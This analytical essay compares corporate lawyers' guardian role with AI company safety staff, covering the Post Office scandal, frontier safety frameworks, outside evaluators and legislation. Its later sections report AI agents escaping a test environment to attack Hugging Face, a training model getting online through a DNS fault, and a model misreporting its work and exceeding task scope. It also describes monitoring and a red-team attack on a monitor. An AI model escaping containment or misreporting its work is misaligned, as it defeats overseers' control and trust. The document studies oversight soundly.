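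Aujard told the inquiry that he regarded the problem with Jenkins as a historic issue that Cartwright King was already dealing with. Dawson and Steward think he was confused about how his accountability to Vennells fitted with his duty to take critical issues to the board. They say he should have told the chair if he thought the directors were deciding on incomplete information, even though he was not a director. Perkins, the chair, sat on the committee, so he could have told her at the meeting.

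His case complicates the idea that a newcomer will judge better than someone who has worked on the problem. He did judge better, since he wanted to stop, but his fresh view of the decision was of little use while he told no one what it was based on.

### Too close to management or too far from the board

Crichton's position looks more like the isolation that Heineman fears than the partnership he recommends. Dawson and Steward describe a legal function that was almost "semi-detached" from the business, and a chief executive who was happy to leave legal matters to lawyers. The general counsel was not a director and did not regularly attend board meetings. Crichton has said that she opposed the Post Office bringing its own prosecutions, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a lawyer whom the business has won over.

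However, Crichton was responsible for the legal work on prosecutions while overseeing a review that could discredit it, and the board then asked her for a post-mortem on her own handling of that review. Cartwright King, the outside law firm, was in a similar position because it had run prosecutions and then reviewed whether they were sound. The review went back only to 2010. When another outside firm told Crichton about the possible conflict, she arranged for a senior barrister, Brian Altman, to oversee the work. Altman knew that Jenkins was a tainted witness, but the experts found no sign that he or the general counsel made the board understand why that mattered.

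These conflicts arose because people were asked to review their own work, and a lawyer who had never given commercial advice could have faced them too. Embedded guardians still risk the same conflicts, because they may later have to examine decisions they helped make.

The experts say the failure to tell the board about Clarke's advice cannot be "laid simply on the GCs", because the chair and chief executive share responsibility for making candid advice possible. They also found that executives and directors had commissioned plenty of expert advice but often did not know what to do with it. Better access for Crichton would have given the directors the facts, but they had also failed to examine a report they already had.

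The Post Office Project, an academic project on which Richard Moorhead works, suggests a darker explanation: so many people may have made similar errors because of a deliberate cover-up or a shared habit of ignoring problems. The board had other pressing concerns, including government funding, the brand and the Post Office's separation from Royal Mail. The published evidence about governance doesn't settle which explanation is right, but the inquiry's remaining volumes may.

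### A later general counsel and the rule to "advise not decide"

The general counsel's role became more openly executive under Jane MacLeod, who held the post from 2015 to 2019, when sub-postmasters took the Post Office to court. The interim chief executive told Ben Foat, who succeeded MacLeod, that she had made operational and business decisions, particularly about that litigation. Foat's account, in *Sixth Witness Statement of Benjamin Andrew Foat* (2024), is second-hand because it describes a period before he took over.

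After a judge ruled against it in 2019, the Post Office adopted the slogan "advise not decide", meaning that lawyers would advise and the executives or the board would decide. Foat became a non-voting adviser to the executive committee, and he argues that this gives in-house lawyers more independence and makes it clearer who their client is. It also means that whoever advises on whether to fight a case does not later have to defend the decision to fight it.

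The change did not fully last. From September 2021 to July 2023, Foat temporarily oversaw the teams handling compensation and the public inquiry. Others made the decisions, but he managed the two directors and reported on their work. He had warned that the job could undermine his position as an adviser, and he says he never had enough information, control or authority to do it properly.

The Post Office had also given the job of company secretary, which MacLeod had held, to someone else. Foat said this left him, as general counsel, with less access to the board. He attended only when invited for particular items, had no say in the agendas and did not see certain papers. He later recommended an outside review of the company's governance and asked several times for a copy of the draft, but could not get one. He thought a general counsel should attend board meetings without a vote, and would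 otherwise struggle to know about all the company's legal risks.

Foat has an interest in how the inquiry sees his conduct, so his account of who kept him out needs corroboration. But the practical problem he describes is plausible, and it fits the American finding that companies have fewer violations when the chief legal officer is also corporate secretary. When the Post Office took business decisions away from its general counsel, it also took away some of the access that would have helped her detect and escalate problems, though it could have left that access in place.

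### Discipline and new guidance in England

English regulators have been slow to bring cases against individual lawyers. In June 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, made its first two referrals to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal in connection with the scandal. According to Legal Cheek's *SRA charges first solicitors tied to Post Office scandal* (2026), the SRA alleges that MacLeod "failed to co-operate fully" with the inquiry's request for oral evidence between April and July 2024. The other solicitor, Nicholas Gould, had represented a former sub-postmistress, not the Post Office. He faces allegations about his conduct towards two clients, including his fees and a breach of confidentiality.

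Neither set of allegations is proven, and neither concerns what an in-house lawyer did about Horizon during the prosecutions. The cases therefore provide no evidence yet about whether MacLeod failed as a guardian. At a preliminary hearing in October, the SRA's barrister opposed her request to attend the tribunal remotely from Australia (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Post Office former senior lawyer slammed over remote Tribunal request*).

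More cases may follow. In spring 2026 the SRA had 20 open investigations into solicitors and firms that acted for the Post Office, and the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, had ten, according to City AM's *Barristers that ‘failed in duties’ to face probe over Post Office scandal*. Police were separately focusing on 15 suspects, and Rowe reports they had interviewed 12 under caution. Files for prosecutors may not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028.

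In November 2024 the SRA also published guidance to clarify the duties of in-house solicitors, covering how to identify the client, report concerns, conduct internal investigations and handle legal privilege. It emphasises that the client is normally the organisation rather than the manager giving instructions, which addresses the confusion the experts saw in Aujard. But the guidance explains existing duties, and it cannot require boards to include their general counsel in meetings.

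Enforcing those duties may now be harder. In September 2026 the High Court ruled that the SRA has no statutory power to compel anyone to produce legally privileged material, and the SRA is seeking to appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The Bar Standards Board has no power to compel evidence at all, and the independent board that advises on Horizon compensation has warned that some cases could fail as a result (Rose, 2026, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*).

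The ruling matters especially for in-house lawyers because much of what they tell a board is privileged. A regulator checking whether a general counsel escalated a warning may need to see advice that the company can withhold. The Post Office only partly waived privilege for the inquiry, and Foat says the limits prevented him from explaining some of his own advice.

### What failures alone cannot show

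Investigators examined these companies because something had gone badly wrong, which makes it easy to blame any arrangement the companies happened to have. Suppose 90 of 100 large companies place risk officers inside their business units and the other ten keep them at headquarters. If one company in ten has a scandal under either arrangement, nine of the ten scandals will involve embedded risk officers. Someone who read only the official reports could conclude that embedding is dangerous, even though it made no difference.

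If embedding instead doubled the risk, so that only one in twenty of the companies with risk officers at headquarters had a scandal, the share of scandals involving an embedded officer would rise from 90 to about 95 per cent. Three cases, or even thirty, are too few to distinguish between these two situations. To measure the effect, a researcher also needs to know how many companies use each arrangement and avoid scandal.

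Another difficulty is that Clarke's advice stands out now because we know what happened to the sub-postmasters. When Crichton received it in 2013, she was also dealing with other legal opinions, a political dispute and a quarrel with her own chair. These pressures don't excuse her silence, because the advice was alarming even then. But many warnings look clearer in hindsight, and investigators rarely describe false alarms.

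A company's own record could provide a fairer comparison. GM recalled many cars for other defects while its lawyers were settling ignition switch claims. A researcher could list those defects and check how often a lawyer noticed one first, whom she told and how long the recall took. The switch would look like an exception if litigators had regularly brought other defects to the general counsel, but if they never had, GM's division of work would be a more convincing explanation.

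The cases are still useful for checking how a proposed safeguard can fail. GM had a written duty to escalate, Wells Fargo had auditors who answered to the board, and the Post Office replaced its general counsel with someone who had not worked on the problem. None of these was enough by itself. They may work well at other companies, but one alone may not be enough there either.

Closeness can also help someone see what outsiders miss. While working for the firm that ran the prosecutions, Clarke discovered that Jenkins was an unreliable witness. A lawyer with no part in the prosecutions might not have discovered this. Clarke's advice led the Post Office to review past cases, though he didn't have the authority to correct the convictions, and his firm was a poor choice to carry out the review.

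A well-documented case of an embedded lawyer stopping serious misconduct is much harder to find. The closest example in the research on in-house lawyers is Attorney Y at Alphacorp, who raised the undisclosed negotiations in a memo. The stakes were modest, and the case is known only because two researchers asked. If the company had kept the negotiations quiet and ended up in court, the record might have been much fuller.

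## How safety staff at AI companies seek influence

Safety staff at AI companies test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and study why models misbehave. Some of this work also makes a model more useful to customers. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that a coding agent her company is developing sometimes reports test runs that never happened. The product team wants to fix that too, because customers won't trust an agent that misreports its work. If she finds the cause, the team has a reason to consult her earlier about the next version, and she may then notice a danger that no customer would complain about.

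Safety staff at an AI company act as partners when they improve a product, run its evaluations or fix its failures, in the hope that product teams will bring them into decisions sooner. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have said little in public about how well this works. The most detailed first-hand accounts come from ethics workers, who did a similar job earlier. Technology companies began hiring them in larger numbers around 2018 to prevent unfair or harmful products.

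### Ethics owners and the fear of being a roadblock

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. They call these people "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon someone who "owns" a project oversees it across the company. A senior research leader said people must feel that an ethics process "adds value and is not a massive roadblock", or they will ignore it, because nothing forces them to use it. Many ethics owners described the benefit as a better product, and one said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

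An ethics owner who wants engineers to cooperate gives them something familiar, such as a checklist or software that measures bias. Metcalf and colleagues worried that the engineers could then finish the checklist and conclude that they had dealt with ethics, even if nobody had asked whether the company should build the product. The researchers compared this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers at NASA followed reasonable risk procedures but gradually learned to carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong.

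Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Those embedded in product teams often had to report their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, which captured little of what they were trying to achieve.

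Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The tactic can give an adviser influence even if she has never helped the product team, but only if managers believe a journalist might find out.

The researchers also held a workshop where 13 groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to directors and investors, to be able to veto AI systems regardless of any other consideration. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so the workshop is better evidence of what supporters felt was missing than of whether a veto would work.

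### Helping to make a better product

The clearest description of the strategy comes from a doctoral student called Kate in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Kate had worked in AI ethics at several companies and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She approached product teams with the idea that "I'm here to help you make a better product", because in her experience everyone could support that.

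Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the interviewees may not be typical. The interviewees' companies had seldom given them authority, and they relied on persuasion. One of them, Dave, asked around to learn who had the most influence on a team, and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results.

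Several ethics workers had good experiences when a team consulted them while still designing a product, because their suggestions could change its direction. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought that most of the anger at ethics reviews came from teams hearing about problems late. This supports the idea that early access makes advice easier to accept. But teams often came to the ethics workers after training a model and shortly before its planned launch.

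The ethics workers also tended to focus on teams that already cared, and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it can leave the riskiest products unexamined. A director called Siva told the researchers that ethical problems rarely came up and that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

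Presenting a problem as a matter of product quality works best if customers would also notice the problem. Several interviewees gave an example where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to that feature. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harm unaddressed than by making its product less engaging. He never saw such proof while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

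Influence that depends on personal relationships is also easy to lose. James had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. An ethics worker can spend a year earning a product manager's trust before that manager moves to another project.

Objecting openly carried more personal risk than helping. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that pushing loudly to slow a product down was risky because the company's process had no place for it. Dave left a job where he had started the company's AI ethics work. He expected to someday find a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower, and he realised that nothing would protect him. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups faced more risk, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

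Dave put himself at risk by objecting, not by acting as a partner, so his case isn't evidence of erosion. Kate, like the compliance officers who avoided the word "ethics", may end up raising only the problems she can describe in her vocabulary.

### Research since 2025

The job has become more professional since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do this work. Newer studies describe dedicated jobs and routine tests for fairness, and at some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. The people doing it often have to fit their tests into budgets and deadlines that product teams set.

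Many safety staff still win support by telling leaders that responsible products protect customers' trust, the company's reputation and its long-term profits. Some teams have also taken more interest after customers asked for models that explain their decisions. But several of the studies warn that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance, and that some companies adopt ethical practices only when these suit the business.

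That warning rests mostly on what practitioners say. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Practitioners are well placed to see when a company is making only a token effort, but they can't know whether a different argument would have led it to do more.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a later interview study, gives an example of how helping the company can differ from protecting people. One participant compared the company's risks and its workers' risks to partly overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. An adviser who looks only for risks to the company will miss those that fall only on workers. Product developers can also act as guardians, as when one development team in the study decided that photographs in its tool carried "too much risk of harm" to workers, although frontline practitioners wanted them.

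Most of this research covers fairness, privacy and transparency rather than the severe risks that concern safety staff at the leading AI developers. Those staff have an advantage that Kate and Dave lacked, because their companies have published rules that make some releases depend on safety tests.

### Who can hold a release

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

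At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards. The company says the group can recommend anything from approving a release to further tests or stronger protections. Leadership can accept or reject its advice. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. That person can accept any remaining risk and also decides what resources the safety work gets.

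Under these rules, safety staff can detect a danger and escalate it, but they can't block a release themselves. They still have some leverage beyond persuasion. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, a chief executive who wants to release anyway has to overrule his own safety leaders on a question the company has promised to take seriously.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can also delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. But OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so a researcher whose warning the leadership had rejected would need another way to reach the directors.

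In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work under the framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). The post is in the Safety Systems team, so the people who run these evaluations work inside the company's ordinary management structure. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so some of these powers may change.

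One safety official at Anthropic had a stronger position in 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decision with the board before deployment, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic revises the policy often, so these requirements may have changed. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so the same person helped lead its research and judged whether the resulting models were safe to release.

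Anthropic has also promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, though *Who Can Say No?* (2026) objects that the evaluators will have no power to stop anything.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 leaves approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a deliberately critical argument about how much such bodies matter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The critics point out that DeepMind admits in its safety case that economic incentives could weaken oversight, but offers no governance structure there to prevent it. They want defined powers to escalate and veto. Their criticism covers only one document, so it doesn't establish that DeepMind hasn't defined those powers elsewhere.

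### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike's career at OpenAI is a good test of whether useful safety work earns lasting influence. He was a senior author on the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which described using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to follow instructions. The research aimed to make models do what people intend, which is a safety goal, but it also made them much better products. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI later used a similar method to build ChatGPT.

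In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. On 17 May 2024 Leike explained on X why he had resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

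Leike chose to resign, and no outside event is known to have forced him to, although Sutskever left in the same week. The earlier successes did not get the team the computing power that Leike thought it needed, and he had no way to make OpenAI provide it. Supporters of the partner role can still argue that the company would never have created such a team without those successes.

Leike complained mainly about resources and priorities, so his complaint doesn't show whether safety staff could have stopped a particular release. Later that month OpenAI announced the board committee on safety and security (OpenAI, 2025). His resignation may have prompted this change, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

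### What OpenAI held back in 2026

Metcalf and colleagues observed in 2019 that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. OpenAI was more open in 2026, after hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Both decisions followed this public failure, so they provide little evidence about whether safety staff could have won a pause without one.

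OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. As its framework allows, OpenAI chose to release the model with stronger safeguards rather than withhold it.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a fault in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology news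 site IT之家. It is not publicly known who ordered the halt.

The September halt is better evidence of internal guardian work than the August pause, because no outsider had to discover the problem. But the earlier failure probably helped make the halt possible, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the records of that attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

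OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The public accounts do not make clear whether safety staff can give that instruction without a senior executive's approval.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said it had improved in other ways, such as giving up less readily on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests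 Flag Safety Concerns*).

This is the strongest public example of safety tests stopping a release, and stopping it had a commercial cost. OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start, and Anthropic released a competing model on the same day. But customers would also mind the faults, as they would with the coding agent that claims to have run its tests. A model that worked perfectly for its users but was dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test of whether safety staff can stop a release.

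Jain explained the decision in public, but the reports don't establish who made it. The 2025 framework left final decisions on release to the chief executive or his delegate, so safety staff may have recommended the delay and leadership agreed. The chief executive, Sam Altman, may also have already wanted to wait, as he had publicly called for slower AI development earlier that month.

No regulator is known to have ordered the delay, but OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. These pressures may have helped safety staff get their way, and they make it hard to tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision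 without them.

OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. If a later version fails the same tests when no hearing or lawsuit is pending, the company's response will be better evidence of how much influence its safety staff have.

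## What the corporate evidence predicts for AI safety staff

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a single decision, and outsiders can't tell who made it. Research on company lawyers, risk officers and auditors covers far more people and many more years, so it may help predict what happens to safety staff who make themselves useful. How well it applies to them depends on how similar the jobs are.

### How safety staff differ from company lawyers

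A lawyer can refuse to approve a manager's plan on the grounds that she might lose her licence. A safety researcher has no licence, so she can't give that reason, and no professional body will discipline her for approving a dangerous model. The difference may matter less in practice, because regulators seem to have rarely disciplined in-house lawyers for failing as guardians.

A safety researcher owes her company only an employee's ordinary duties, not a lawyer's professional duty to a client. A lawyer's duty would also fit her job poorly. A lawyer who prevents bribery protects her client as well as the public, because bribery can ruin the company that pays the bribe. But when a model helps a stranger build a weapon, the harm falls mainly on people who have no connection with the company.

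The lawyer in the hospital scanner case can also cite a statute against bribery. Safety staff mostly apply standards that their own company wrote and can revise, and experts disagree about what the tests mean. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that researchers can learn much from results about settings they didn't test. In-house lawyers seem best at stopping plain violations, but for these reasons a safety researcher can seldom say that a release is plainly forbidden.

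Safety staff also have no equivalent of Part 205, the rule that can require a lawyer to report suspected violations to the board, and mostly depend on the channels their company provides for raising concerns.

AI safety staff are hard to replace because few people can do their work, and by Gilson's reasoning this makes it safer for them to refuse a request. But his argument also assumed that clients couldn't judge their advisers' work well. Many leaders of AI companies are technical experts, so they may feel qualified to overrule safety staff on what a test result means.

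A researcher who could find another job within weeks has less reason to obey out of fear, and people will listen to her if she leaves. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after researchers had left his company and warned about the technology's dangers. They may have influenced him, though the order of events doesn't prove it. But a company loses a guardian each time one resigns, and the people who stay may be less willing to object.

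Many safety researchers took the job because they fear what advanced AI could do, so indifference should be less of a problem than it was among the elite London lawyers. But strong motives can still bias them. A researcher who thinks her company is more careful than its competitors may sincerely want it to stay ahead, and so interpret an unclear result in favour of release.

### Legal protection and outside evaluators

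California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives safety staff some of the protections and reporting channels they otherwise lack. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, a lower standard than the knowledge Rule 1.13 requires of a lawyer. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague in a similar job who has the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

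SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An ambiguous test result may not meet that definition. But SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself, and it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A researcher may therefore be better protected for reporting that the company skipped a promised test than for reporting that a model worries her. Unlike Part 205, SB 53 doesn't oblige her to report anything, so she can't tell her manager that the law requires her to.

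SB 53 does not list private evaluators among the people a safety employee can go to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could discourage escalation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

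Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, which could help staff who don't want to become whistleblowers. If an auditor asks for the original test results, a researcher can hand them over without accusing anyone. An auditor who reads only the company's summary will miss whatever the researcher or her managers left out.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can remove material in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

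The evaluators can't see customer data, the design of the models or privileged exchanges with lawyers. The exclusion of privileged exchanges could matter after an incident if the company's lawyers lead the investigation.

Outsiders can find things that a company's own staff have missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR also says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, so a company can't threaten to cut its fee. But METR gets access to models from the AI companies, which could threaten to withdraw it.

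Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture has a partner role of its own. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should act as its embedded evaluator.

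The companies have also wanted a say in what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

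Government testers could provide a check that the companies don't choose, but their independence is also in doubt. AP's *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The White House Accord and Schuett's proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of checks in the accord:

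- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

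This resembles the three lines model, with a board committee added as a separate layer. The main difference is that an outside auditor does the independent testing that the three lines model assigns to internal audit. The accord calls the outside auditor and the board committee independent, but not the internal team.

The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review points out that it has no penalties and no agency in charge of checking compliance. It also doesn't set standards for auditors' independence, require anyone to publish the audits, specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding, or explicitly give anyone the power to hold a release.

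CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law.

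Jonas Schuett had proposed a similar structure four years earlier in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research leads and product managers would form the first line. Risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second, and internal auditors who report to the board would form the third. He noted that technical safety and ethics teams seldom see themselves as responsible for risk management, and thought companies should probably not give them second-line duties. If a company took this advice, a safety researcher could help improve a coding agent while someone else judged whether it was safe enough to release.

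Schuett acknowledges that little evidence supports the model. In a 2015 survey, 75 per cent of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, but he could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also says some critics object that second-line staff are too close to the people seeking profit and adopt their attitude to risk. Such staff may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them.

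Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often test it too, and may unintentionally play down worrying results because they have strong incentives to release it quickly. He wants internal auditors to sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. They would also tell the board how far it can trust what executives report, and listen to employees who are afraid to raise concerns with their managers.

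Internal audit fits the finding that people judge badly after taking a side, because the auditor would not have taken one. An internal auditor would also know more about the company than an outsider who visits yearly, although embedded evaluators have narrowed that gap. Schuett accepts that senior managers can influence internal auditors informally, and that few people know both AI and auditing. As at Wells Fargo, a reporting line to the board may not be enough.

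### Five predictions

The predictions that follow are inferences from studies of other companies, and no published study appears to have tested them on safety staff.

Working closely with product teams should help safety staff detect problems more than it helps them say no. In-house lawyers work hard to stay close to managers, but many told Moorhead and Vaughan that their organisation had still gone against important legal advice. The prediction applies to safety staff only if product teams know things that safety staff can't easily learn in other ways. Closeness adds less at a company where every researcher can read every test log. The prediction would look wrong if companies changed releases much more often after objections from safety staff who worked closely with product teams than after equally well-founded objections from staff who kept their distance.

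Erosion should be worst where the standard is vague. In the experiment with auditors, bias appeared where the accounting rules were unclear, and general counsel seem to police serious illegality better than aggressive accounting. A limit on the share of test attacks a model completes leaves less room for wishful thinking than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". This assumes that safety staff care whether the model passes. An outsider could check the prediction by grading old test results without knowing the original verdicts. Finding that embedded staff had leaned towards release just as strongly under precise standards as under vague ones would count against it.

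Large shareholdings should make safety staff less likely to look for problems if they face no personal liability for missing them. Morse and colleagues linked stock pay to weaker monitoring by lawyers but not to weaker compliance work, where a lawyer's personal risk may be greater. Fines under SB 53 fall on the company, so a researcher has little to lose personally. The effect should be stronger among senior staff, because it requires that a researcher can choose what to investigate and thinks the answer could affect the value of her shares. It would count against this prediction if senior staff with large holdings investigated as many odd results as similar colleagues with small ones.

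Safety staff's refusals should hold more often where the company has a written threshold and the staff have a second reporting line outside product management. Insiders made smaller profits from trades that needed the general counsel's approval, and banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis. Neither study tested a threshold and a reporting line together. The survey of controllers also raises doubt, because it indirectly linked a stronger reporting line to headquarters with more misreporting. The prediction assumes that the executive who wants the release can't quickly rewrite the threshold, and that the second line leads to someone who can overrule that executive. It would be wrong if companies with both safeguards ignored or loosened their thresholds as often as companies with neither.

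If product teams can choose who reviews their models, they will probably come to favour lenient reviewers, as managers at Alphacorp did with lawyers. This can happen only where there are several reviewers, their reputations are known, and no fixed system assigns the work. AI companies could also favour lenient outside evaluators, since Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. If reviewers who had delayed one release got as much work afterwards as those who hadn't, that would be evidence against this prediction.

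### An ambiguous result a week before launch

Suppose an AI company plans to release a coding agent next Tuesday. Its published framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes at least 20 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A safety researcher embedded in the product team has spent three months making the agent more reliable. She tests the agent on 50 attacks, and it completes nine, or 18 per cent. In four of the other runs, the testing software crashed before the attack ended. An engineer mentions at lunch that the software tends to crash when the agent gets deep into the target system.

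If all four interrupted attacks would have succeeded, the score should be 13 out of 50, or 26 per cent. Even if all four would have failed, the small number of runs leaves a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 31 per cent for the agent's underlying success rate. Repairing the software and repeating the four runs would take ten days.

If the company has only its embedded team, the researcher has to decide how to count the crashes. The product manager suggests treating them as failures. The framework doesn't forbid this, and the researcher did the same with an earlier model, whose crashes seemed to be random. She built much of the agent and wants the launch to go well. She reports 18 per cent and mentions "some software interruptions" in an appendix. The safety leaders who read her report see a model below the threshold.

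She could instead tell the head of product that the result is unclear. He would probably listen because she has helped his team before, but he has promised customers a date and can point out that 18 is less than 20. Since the framework has no rule for unfinished runs, the outcome depends on how hard she is willing to push someone she will need for the next model.

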